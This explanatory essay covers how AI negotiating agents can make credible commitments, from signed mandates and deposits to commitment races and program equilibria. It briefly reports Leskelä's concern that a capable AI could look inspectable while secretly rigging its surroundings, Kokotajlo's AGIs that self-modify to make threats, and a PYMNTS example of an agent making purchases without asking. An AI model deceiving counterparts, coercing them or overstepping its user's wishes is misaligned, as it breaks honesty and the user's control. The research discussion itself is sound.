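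**Inspectable code** lets a counterpart verify what a program will do with a given input. Programs that read each other can also make their commitments depend on one another. The counterpart still has to know that the code it read is the code now running, and that the owner can't swap it out. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, describes a similar gap for AI systems far more capable than today's. Such a system might rebuild itself so that others can read it easily, after secretly arranging something in its surroundings that changes the outcome. Breaking the system into small readable parts may not solve the problem either, because the system could use a trustworthy part in an underhand way.

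Signed mandates, like those of the Agent Payments Protocol, prove that the holder of a particular key approved a text and that nobody has altered it since. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to NDTV Profit, that Anthropic was considering digitally signed documents that would verify a user's instructions and objectives, and the rules the agent must follow. The company was also consulting law firms about how lawyers negotiate for clients, and considering how often agents should ask their users for guidance. Anthropic declined to comment.

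A signature doesn't prove that the buyer has signed only one mandate. A buyer can sign one for 70 in the morning and another for 90 in the afternoon, unless the first forbids this and someone enforces it. A document that sets out the user's objectives may also reveal more to the seller than the user would like. And a budget leaves many choices to the agent. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent with a $3,000 holiday budget that accepts a nonrefundable fare and adds travel insurance without asking.

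The Legal Context Protocol, which PYMNTS describes, is meant to close some of this gap. It records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and it holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. That protects the user, but it weakens the claim that the agent has no authority to go higher, because a user with a phone can approve a higher price in seconds, while Schelling's board couldn't meet for months.

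**Deposits** make breaking a commitment cost money, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer. Suppose the camera buyer, who would pay up to 100 dollars, places 31 dollars with an outsider and will lose it if they pay more than 70 for the camera. The deposit proves how much the buyer would lose by breaking the commitment, but not that the loss is large enough to deter them. A buyer with a real limit of 120 could pay 85, forfeit the 31 and still be 4 dollars better off than with no deal.

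In lecture slides on strategic contracts, the economist Levent Kockesen describes a similar device for an established firm that faces a newcomer. The firm signs a contract to pay an outsider more if it accommodates the newcomer than if it fights. This cancels the benefit of accommodating, so the newcomer stays away if it can see the contract and nobody can renegotiate it. Renegotiation could also undo the camera buyer's deposit. If the seller holds out for 85, the outsider will get nothing from a failed sale, so it gains by returning the deposit for a fee of 5. The buyer then spends 90 in total and still gains 10. A seller who foresees this will hold out. The deposit works better with a holder that cannot bargain, such as a program that releases the money only under fixed rules.

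**Escrow**, in which a third party holds the money until the seller has delivered, supports a buyer's promise to pay better than it supports a claimed price limit. It proves that the buyer has the 80 dollars and can't withhold them once the camera arrives. It doesn't stop the buyer from offering more, and someone still has to judge whether the camera matches its description. Leskelä imagines a very powerful system acting as a third party that checks whether other AI systems intend to keep their promises, but warns that running it could cost more than the extra agreements are worth.

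**Reputation** requires no special machinery, but it shows only how a party has behaved, and the counterpart must infer what the party will do from a limited record. Reputation gives a party reason to keep its word as long as future business is worth more than what it could gain by breaking its word today. An owner can also retire an agent with a bad record and launch another under a new name, so a reputation is more informative when it belongs to the owner. Leskelä suggests that trust might spread through networks. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history, B could vouch for A and C to each other. Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to plausible practice shaky.

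These devices can work together. A cap of 70 is fairly convincing if a payment provider enforces it, a signed mandate shows it to the seller, and the owner can't raise it or open another account before the offer expires.

### Commitments with a release price

A commitment that nobody can undo can leave a party bound to a bad deal if circumstances change. A contingency contract addresses this by making obligations depend on future events, but the parties have to foresee those events and be able to verify them. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser instead proposed levelled-commitment contracts for automated negotiation, in which each party may withdraw for any reason by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance.

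Suppose the camera's seller, with a limit of 60, and its buyer, with a limit of 100, agree on a price of 80 for delivery next week. There is a 20% chance that a collector will offer the seller 150 before then. If the contract is fully binding, each side gains 20 whatever happens. Suppose instead that the seller can withdraw by paying the buyer a penalty of 40. If no collector appears, the sale goes ahead and each side still gains 20. If one does, the seller accepts the 150 and gains 50 after paying the penalty, while the buyer gains 40 without getting the camera. On average the seller now gains 26 and the buyer 24, so the joint surplus rises from 40 to 50.

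Any penalty between 20 and 70 dollars would benefit both the buyer and the seller. Below 20, the buyer would rather have the camera than the compensation, and above 70, the seller would turn the collector away. Under a fully binding contract, the seller could still ask the buyer to give up the camera when the collector appears, but they would have to haggle over the 70 dollars at stake, and the collector might not wait.

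Release penalties also give each side a reason to stall. If the buyer has meanwhile found the same camera elsewhere for 50, both parties want to withdraw, but each would prefer that the other withdraw first and pay the penalty. They may both wait too long and complete a sale that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser accounted for this behaviour and showed that levelled commitment can still leave both sides better off than full commitment, and can allow some deals that full commitment would rule out.

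The size of the penalty also determines how well a commitment works as a bargaining tactic. If the camera buyer can exceed its cap of 70 dollars by paying a 10-dollar penalty, it will still pay up to 90 for the camera, and a seller who knows this has little reason to accept 70.

### An experiment with self-imposed penalties

When a party accepts a penalty, the counterpart can also learn something about that party. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) tested this in an online experiment with 2,041 people, reported in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*. A seller has sold a defective phone, and only the seller knows whether the defect is worth 150 points or 50. The buyer knows the larger figure is twice as likely. The seller makes one settlement offer. If the buyer refuses, they go to trial, where each pays 30 points in costs and the seller must pay the full value of the defect.

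In some groups, the seller could also promise to pay the same amount again to a research fund if the buyer refused the offer. This promise puts 150 points at risk for a seller with a weak case but only 50 for one with a strong case, so it should make a low offer more believable. Each participant played 12 rounds against a robot with a fixed program, so the experiment doesn't show how two people, or two AI agents, would treat each other.

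Sellers with strong cases used the penalty in about 32% of rounds, and those with weak cases in 24%. When the robot seller offered 20 points, the amount that a buyer with a weak claim could expect from a trial after costs, human buyers accepted 13.9% of the time without the penalty and 19.4% with it. In the equilibrium that Guerra and colleagues used as a benchmark, the acceptance rates are about 38% and 68%. So buyers could see the penalty and had no reason to doubt it, but still gave it much less weight than the theory implies. People may also underuse such powers themselves. In a bargaining experiment in Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), responders who could commit in advance exploited the option, but less than theory predicts.

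Trials became rarer when human sellers could use the penalty, falling from 54% to 45% for strong cases and from 30% to 26% for weak ones. Part of this drop came from the design, because the robot buyers were programmed to accept more offers that carried a penalty. Sellers didn't benefit from having the option. Those with strong cases ended with about 85 points either way, largely because many attached the penalty to offers of around 50, where it adds risk but little credibility. In theory, the penalty helps sellers only with offers of about 30 or less. Sellers with weak cases did slightly worse with the option, ending with 219 points instead of 224.

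The option to add a penalty also affected offers made without one. A robot seller with a weak case always offered 120 points, the most a buyer could get from a trial after costs. Buyers accepted 92% of these offers when no penalty was available, but only 86% when the seller could have added one and hadn't. A buyer who refused gained nothing, and the seller lost another 60 points. Guerra and colleagues call this "signaling by omission", and suggest that buyers suspected the seller of holding something back. If signed mandates become common, an agent that negotiates without one may face the same suspicion, even when its offer is good.

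## When both sides commit to a demand

Before a wage negotiation, union officials may persuade their members that the company can afford $2, and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without losing their posts or control of the members. If the managers understand this, they must pay $2 or face a strike. Schelling used this example to show how a party that can't concede can get the better deal. But managers can also commit themselves, by convincing their shareholders that paying more than $1.60 would be a scandal. If both sides have done this, the result is a strike that neither wanted.

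The two sides can't commit to incompatible demands in the Stackelberg model, because the follower sees the leader's commitment before choosing. Schelling dropped that assumption by imagining that people in his "cross my heart" society bargain by letter. A commitment binds its author on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, both parties are bound to incompatible final offers, and there is no sale. Someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no letter can deter that person from signing and the other party knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

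### Two demands for 80

Suppose a buyer and a seller have a surplus of 100 dollars to divide. Before they talk, each can try to bind its agent to a demand for 80 dollars, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. Each attempt holds with probability *q*, independently of the other. An attempt might fail, for example, because a payment provider doesn't enforce the cap or because the agent's owner can still lift it. If only one attempt holds, that side gets 80 dollars and the other gets 20. If neither holds, they split the surplus evenly. If both hold, they reach an impasse and get nothing.

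Against a rival that doesn't try, an attempt earns 80*q* + 50(1 − *q*) on average, or 50 + 30*q*, which is always more than 50. Against a rival that does try, holding back earns 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 30*q*. Trying as well earns 80 or 20 with probability *q*(1 − *q*) each, and 50 with probability (1 − *q*)². That averages 50 − 50*q*², which is more than holding back earns when *q* is below 0.6.

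When *q* is 0.5, the average payoffs are as follows, with the buyer's first:

| | Seller tries | Seller holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer tries | 37.5, 37.5 | 65, 35 |
| Buyer holds back | 35, 65 | 50, 50 |

Each side does better by trying to commit to a demand, whatever the other does, so both try. A quarter of their negotiations then end in an impasse, which lowers each side's expected payoff to 37.5, from the 50 it would get if both held back.

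When *q* is above 0.6, the game resembles chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. At *q* = 0.9, a side that expects its rival to try gets an average of 23 by holding back and only 9.5 by trying. In two of the equilibria, exactly one side tries and there is never an impasse. But the buyer and seller are in identical positions, so nothing in the game determines which should give way. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each tries with probability 0.6/*q*, which is two-thirds when *q* is 0.9. The chance that both sides try and both attempts hold in this equilibrium is 36%, whatever the value of *q*, and each side gets an average of 32.

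More reliable commitments can therefore make both sides worse off. When *q* is 0.1, both sides try to commit, but only 1% of negotiations fail. When *q* rises to 0.6, the failure rate rises to 36%. Making commitments even more reliable brings no improvement unless the parties find a way to decide who will hold back.

### Demanding everything, or only half

If both sides are going to try to commit anyway, neither has much reason to demand only 80. When both commitments hold, each side gets nothing whether it demanded 80 or 100, and when only one holds, the side that made it earns more with the larger demand. Suppose both demand the full 100. Against a rival that tries to commit, a side earns 50 − 50*q* by holding back and 50 − 50*q*² by trying. Trying is better whenever *q* is less than 1, so the threshold of 0.6 no longer applies.

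Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that the parties cannot reach an efficient compromise in such a setting, even when they can freely compensate each other. Either one side takes everything or there is costly conflict. In their 2008 version, committing has a small cost, and they repeatedly eliminated every strategy that is worse than some remaining alternative whatever the other side does. If attempts to commit can fail, only one outcome survives, and it ends in conflict with probability *q*².

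If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain possible: one party takes everything, the other does, or conflict is highly likely. The small cost of committing matters because a party that is certain its rival will commit gets nothing either way, and can save the cost by not committing. In the version with demands for 100, if committing costs 1 dollar, each side tries to commit 98% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and about 96% of negotiations fail.

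The parties could try to avoid this by both committing to 50, but Vincent Crawford's 1982 model helps explain why that may not work. As Dutta (2011) recounts in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford assumed that each side can back down from its demand at a loss, and that only that side knows how large its loss would be. He showed that if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

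Compatible demands can be unstable even when backing down will probably cost nothing. Suppose two parties are dividing a surplus of 100, and each learns only after making its demand whether backing down would cost it nothing or more than the whole surplus. Let *q* be the probability that a party's cost is high, independent of the other's. If both demand 50, each gets 50. If one demands 100 instead, it gets 100 when only its own cost is high, nothing when both costs are high, and 50 when its own cost is zero. Its average is 50 + 50*q* − 100*q*², which is more than 50 when *q* is between zero and one half. When *q* is a quarter, for example, the average is 56.25. An unequal pair of demands that adds up to 100 is even less stable, because the side with the smaller share has more to gain by demanding everything.

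When *q* is above one half, an even split is stable, but so is the outcome in which both sides demand everything. An unavoidable risk of disagreement can still be small. If *q* is a quarter and both sides demand everything, they reach an impasse only about 6% of the time.

### Paying to back down

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) treats commitments as partial. Each side announces the share it wants but can later accept less at a cost. The Nash bargaining solution, taking these costs into account, then determines the division. Under certain assumptions about the costs, there is only one equilibrium, and a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down.

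For example, suppose every dollar the buyer concedes from its announced demand costs it another 2 dollars in lost reputation, while the seller loses no reputation by conceding. In equilibrium, the buyer demands 75 dollars and the seller 25. Conceding a dollar would cost the buyer 3 dollars, or 4% of its gain, and the seller 1 dollar, which is also 4%. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, so these percentages are equal at the solution. The two demands add up to the 100 dollars available, so there is no impasse and neither side has to back down. The buyer gains at the seller's expense because conceding would damage the buyer's reputation.

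In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) also derived the power to commit from the cost of conceding, but made that power depend on the demands. Bargainers who are familiar with each other don't stick to a plan that both would like to replace, and they agree immediately. As conceding becomes very costly, they divide the gains in fixed proportions, following a solution proposed by the economist Ehud Kalai. Other bargainers may change their demands gradually and agree only after a delay.

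### Waiting for the other side to give in

A party may also stand firm without any binding device if the other side suspects that it is stubborn. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) gave each negotiator a small chance of being obstinate, which means always demanding the same share and rejecting anything less. Rational negotiators can imitate obstinate ones, which leads to a war of attrition. Each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede first, although delay makes an agreement worth less to both.

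Suppose both sides demand $80 of a $100 surplus, and each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by 3%. A rational buyer could concede now and get $20. Waiting another week costs it 3% of that, or 60 cents, so it is just willing to wait if there is a 1% chance that the seller will concede that week and give it an extra $60. The seller faces the same choice. In equilibrium, each side therefore concedes at a rate of about 1% a week and expects no more than the $20 it could have had at the start. Delay uses up most of the surplus. If each side initially had a 1% chance of being obstinate, it would take almost nine years before any party still holding out was certain to be obstinate.

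The seller does much better by demanding 60. The buyer would now get 40 by conceding, so each week of waiting costs it 1.20 dollars. It would gain only 40 more if the seller gave in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the seller has a 3% chance of conceding each week. A rational seller would therefore concede at that rate, and one that keeps holding out soon looks obstinate. By similar arithmetic, the buyer concedes at only 1.5% a week, so it builds a reputation for obstinacy half as fast. To make up the difference, the buyer must concede at the start with a probability of 90%. The seller's expected gain rises from 20 to 56, and the buyer's from 20 to 40.

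Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as the chance that a negotiator is obstinate approaches zero. If there are also many kinds of obstinate negotiator to imitate, each party's share becomes inversely proportional to its impatience. For example, a seller who is half as impatient as the buyer gets two-thirds of the surplus.

*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) describes another cause of delay. Commitments expire at random times, after which a party can make a new one. This too leads to a war of attrition, which delays agreement.

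### Why the models disagree about impasse

These models predict very different rates of failed negotiation, largely because they differ in what the parties can do once their demands clash. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's earlier model, the parties can do nothing more if both commitments hold. In Muthoo's, they can back down by accepting a known penalty, and in Abreu and Gul's, they can wait. An AI agent whose spending cap expires at midnight may delay a sale for a day, while one with a program that nobody can alter may lose the sale altogether.

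*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* examines commitments that last for only one round. The parties take turns making offers and can commit before each round. When committing costs almost nothing and there are many rounds, the party that responds to the first offer gets slightly more than the party that makes it. If a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, the responder gets about 53% of the surplus and the proposer about 47%, so none is lost. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model of alternating offers, which has no commitment, the party that makes the first offer gets the 53%.

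The outcome also depends on what the parties are uncertain about. In 1953 Nash analysed a game in which both sides make binding demands at the same time, and he reached an efficient result. The parties in his game are uncertain whether their demands fit within the available surplus, so asking for a little more always increases the risk of getting nothing. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, they are uncertain whether the commitments will hold, and once the demands are incompatible, raising one further doesn't increase that risk.

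The outcome also depends on how many people must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Vanberg, models groups whose members can declare before each round that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Restraint by one side in the 80/20 game similarly requires *q* to be above 0.6. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient because the group can leave out a member who demands too much, which a lone buyer and seller cannot do to each other.

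People may also be less aggressive than theorists assume. In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, responders who could commit in advance had the same incentives as proposers in an ultimatum game, where one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Yet the responders' commitments were less aggressive than the proposers' offers. Such restraint would make clashes rarer among people than the models predict, but software need not behave the same way.

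### The commitment race

If the parties can choose when to commit, each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done, because a party that learns its rival is irrevocably committed to demanding 80 does better to accept 20 than to get nothing. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this incentive could have disastrous results among artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can match people across a very broad range of tasks.

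Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, which he defines as agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in and wouldn't retaliate. He also calls them "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless yielding would damage their reputations too much. If both descriptions are right, the agent that commits first can largely control the one that commits later. Repeated dealings don't necessarily prevent this. Game theory's folk theorem shows that long-run relationships can sustain many outcomes, some very unequal.

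Being first here depends less on when an agent commits than on what it knows at the time. An agent that commits on Tuesday without knowing that its rival committed on Monday has not yielded to that commitment. So each agent benefits from committing while it still knows little about the others. Kokotajlo thinks AGIs would also have strong incentives to become "updateless", which roughly means following whatever policy looked best before they learned anything about their situation. Becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

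Agents that commit in a hurry risk making incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each modify themselves to punish bullying severely, but disagree about what bullying is. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can easily conflict. Suppose two AGIs are dividing 100 units of computing capacity, of which one could use all 100 and the other at most 60. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 62.5% of its maximum, so the first gets 62.5 units and the second 37.5. If the first AGI insists on 62.5 and the second on 50, their demands exceed the available capacity by 12.5 units, and each considers the other a bully.

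One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race to commit pushes them to choose before they have thought enough. All of them would benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing early.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AGI could bind itself by altering its own code, could make its threats more believable, and might be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He adds that people do fight, especially where no authority can stop them. A further objection is that any AGI foolish enough to fall for this reasoning would be too foolish to do harm. Kokotajlo replies only that he hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

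Much of the argument depends on the claim that consequentialists are cowards. If an agent is known to refuse 20 no matter what its rival has done, the rival gains nothing by committing to 80. But the refusal must be known before the rival commits, so the agent still has to win a race to protect itself. If it loses, its refusal produces the impasse it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, is more confident than Kokotajlo that a good solution exists.

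In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. This left a more modest claim, that the proposal could keep a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster if both sides race.

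Proportional punishment can limit the damage. Suppose each side demands 51 of the 100. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, which is much better than nothing. If one side instead demanded 70 under the same kind of rule, it would end up with only 28 and its rival with 9, so both would do worse than if it had demanded 51.

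### Partial commitments and closed channels

In Kokotajlo's argument, agents hurry to make firm commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) gives them more choices. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, will eventually bargain through programs that can take each other's contents into account. The bargaining begins once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then report their demands and what they will do if there is no agreement, such as walking away or fighting. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its alternative.

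Much of the strategy happens before that point. An agent can partly bind itself by ruling out some programs before it chooses one. It might promise never to accept less than half, or hand its later decisions to a successor built to follow a particular decision theory. This gives it some protection early while it continues to think about the rest. In the 80/20 game, by contrast, an agent must either try for 80 immediately or leave itself unprotected.

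An agent can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. She can show him that it won't by visibly closing her channel. Schelling's unreachable bargainer had the same advantage. DiGiovanni notes the risk that Bob may close his channel too, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

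Agents can also use the time before bargaining to think further or to develop better ways to commit and to verify commitments. In this model, an agent that waits may therefore gain a more flexible commitment, but it also gives the other side time to act first.

The model is a framework for further work and does not predict how often conflict will occur. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Today's agents can't make fully credible commitments, because their owners can rewrite their prompts, and most negotiators do have private information. He expects that relaxing these assumptions would not greatly change which remedies look most promising. These include safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave neither side worse off than it would otherwise be.

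He does not assume that the agents judge each other's commitments accurately or reach a Nash equilibrium. In the 80/20 game with *q* at 0.9, no equilibrium has an impasse rate above 36%. But if each side is wrongly convinced that the other will hold back, both will try for 80, and 81% of their negotiations will fail.

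## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

In the 80/20 game, both sides risk an impasse because each commits to a fixed demand without knowing whether the other is doing the same. A conditional commitment avoids this because its content depends on what the other party commits to. In principle, it can also make cooperation stable where both sides would otherwise cheat.

### Why a plain promise fails

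Suppose a buyer and a supplier have agreed on terms, and each can honour them (cooperate) or cheat (defect). The supplier can deliver sound parts or shoddy ones, and the buyer can pay in full or invent a complaint to withhold part of the price. Each must choose before seeing what the other does. The buyer's payoff is listed first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
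| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer and the supplier each earn more by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had cheated. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest leads both players to a result that neither wants.

If the buyer binds itself to pay in full, the supplier earns 5 by sending shoddy parts and 3 by sending sound ones. The buyer then gets nothing, which is worse than if it had made no promise. Committing to pay in full with some probability doesn't help either, because the supplier does best by cheating whatever the probability. The buyer's best commitment is therefore to cheat as well, so moving first doesn't help it here as it did in the depot game.

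Suppose the buyer binds itself to cooperate if the supplier is bound to cooperate, and to cheat otherwise. A supplier that makes no commitment can then get a payoff of at most 1. It has a reason to bind itself on the same terms, because it would then get 3.

Commitments that depend on each other can be circular. Suppose a buyer is bound to cooperate only if the supplier is, and the supplier only if the buyer is. These terms are consistent with both being bound and with neither being bound. If each side's software runs the other's to find out which is true, each run starts another and neither program finishes. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) avoids this problem by having the players choose from a fixed list of commitment devices, with a rule that specifies in advance what each device does when paired with any other.

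### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) replaced the devices with computer programs. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for the resulting pair of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the players' choice of programs.

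The simplest cooperating program is known as CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(other_source):
    if other_source == my_source:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

If both sides submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each side gets 3. If the supplier submits anything else, the buyer's program defects, and the supplier gets at most 1. So the pair is an equilibrium. There is no circularity because CliqueBot only compares two texts, which always takes a finite time, and does not predict what the other program will do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, before Tennenholtz's paper. A program doesn't need direct access to its own text, because programmers know how to write code that reproduces itself, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out.

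CliqueBot is fragile because it requires an exact match. If the supplier's copy has an extra space or a renamed variable, both programs defect and each side gets 1, although the two would otherwise behave identically. Two firms that buy their agents from different vendors would almost never cooperate.

One repair is to have a program look for a proof of how the other program will behave. FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Let P be "both programs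 cooperate". The code shows that if P is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues designed a version called DupocBot, which gives up after checking all proofs up to a certain length. Critch's surprising result was that two DupocBots still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues recount this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) and write out the theory in a form that proof-checking software can verify. DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will too, so nobody can exploit it. A supplier facing it can earn at most 3, by cooperating.

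Another repair uses simulation instead of proof. The program described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs interact, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates immediately. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice. A supplier that always cheats would get 5 in the 5% of cases where the buyer's program cooperates immediately and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.20. The method is easy to program and works even when the other side's code is hard to interpret. It fails with three players because each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit.

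All of these programs need access to the other side's code, which firms may refuse to give. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

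### Almost any deal can be an equilibrium

Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments can sustain far more than mutual cooperation. In any two-player game, they can support every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. This is their commitment folk theorem. In symbols, the average payoffs *v*₁ and *v*₂ can arise in an equilibrium if, for each player *i* and its opponent *j*:

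- *v*ᵢ = Σₐ *p*(*a*) *u*ᵢ(*a*), for some probabilities *p*(*a*) of the pairs of actions *a*, the same for both players;
- *v*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = max over σᵢ of min over *a*ⱼ of *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

The first condition requires that the players can produce these payoffs, if necessary by drawing lots among several outcomes. In the second, σᵢ is a possibly random choice of action by player *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the most that player can be sure of getting whatever its opponent does. To sustain such an outcome, each player commits to play its part of the plan if the other makes the matching commitment, and otherwise to limit the other's payoff to *m*. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can decline to make any. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that the same outcomes are possible in indefinitely repeated games.

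In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each side can guarantee itself 1 by cheating. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so does a plan in which the supplier always cooperates while the buyer cheats two-thirds of the time, which on average gives the buyer 4.33 and the supplier 1. The supplier has no reason to reject this plan, because it would still get 1. In the camera sale, each side can guarantee itself a gain of zero by walking away, so every price from 60 to 100 qualifies.

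The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the parties will choose. If the buyer submits a program for the lopsided plan and the supplier submits one for equal cooperation, the texts won't match and both will cheat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also point out that to agree on a particular outcome, the parties may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal, and that each has an incentive to claim it would have done well.

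### Improving a deal without predicting it

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that avoid this question. They assume that principals leave decisions to delegates whose judgment they trust but can't predict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done.

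In their example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. A country with an army would overrun one without, so both representatives raise one. That leaves the following game:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
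| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If neither had an army, each would get 1 if both demanded the desert, and the other payoffs would stay the same.

The two parliaments can therefore tell their representatives not to raise an army, but to decide as though rival demands would still give each side −3. They might do this by tying the representatives' pay to the table above. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they have no reason to decide differently. If both demand the desert, their countries now get 1 each instead of −3. All other results are unchanged.

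Neither parliament needs to estimate how likely war was. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes the demand a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one case in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives make the demand more often, the gain is larger.

Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. The argument also assumes that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The representatives must also treat rival demands as a disaster. If they went by the countries' true payoffs, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. That is worse for a country that would otherwise have gained 2 by winning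 the desert unopposed. A country can use pay to give a human representative the right incentive, but prompting a language model may not have the same effect.

Payments can create safe improvements in other games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a version of chicken in which two drivers get −9 each if they collide and 3 each if both swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the darer gets 5 and the swerver gets 1. If each expects to win, neither will accept a coin toss worth 3 on average. Suppose the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second would never choose this on its own. But the drivers can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and commit to a table that converts what they write into real actions and payments. For example, if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they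 get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

The full table moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. Whatever one driver chooses, the other's better choice stays the same, so both can write down what they would have done anyway. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments substantially increased how often such improvements were possible and how large they were.

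*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a simpler method for negotiating software, called "renegotiation". Two programs compute what they would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both contain the same routine for such cases, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact, which would suit agents whose counterparts can't see their instructions during the negotiation.

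### When each side offers its own payments

In the chicken example, the drivers agree on the payments together. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), asked what happens if each player instead makes its own binding offers of payment before the game. They found that the outcome may be inefficient even when everyone has full information and making contracts costs nothing.

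This can happen with the buyer and the supplier in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If each promises to pay the other 2.50 for cooperating, both do better by cooperating, and each gets 3 after the payments cancel out. But the buyer can gain by promising instead to pay the supplier 1.10 for cooperating and to return whatever the supplier pays it. Returning the payment cancels the incentive the supplier offered, so the buyer now prefers to cheat. The supplier, expecting this, gets 1.10 by cooperating and 1 by cheating, so it cooperates. The buyer earns 5 − 1.10 = 3.90.

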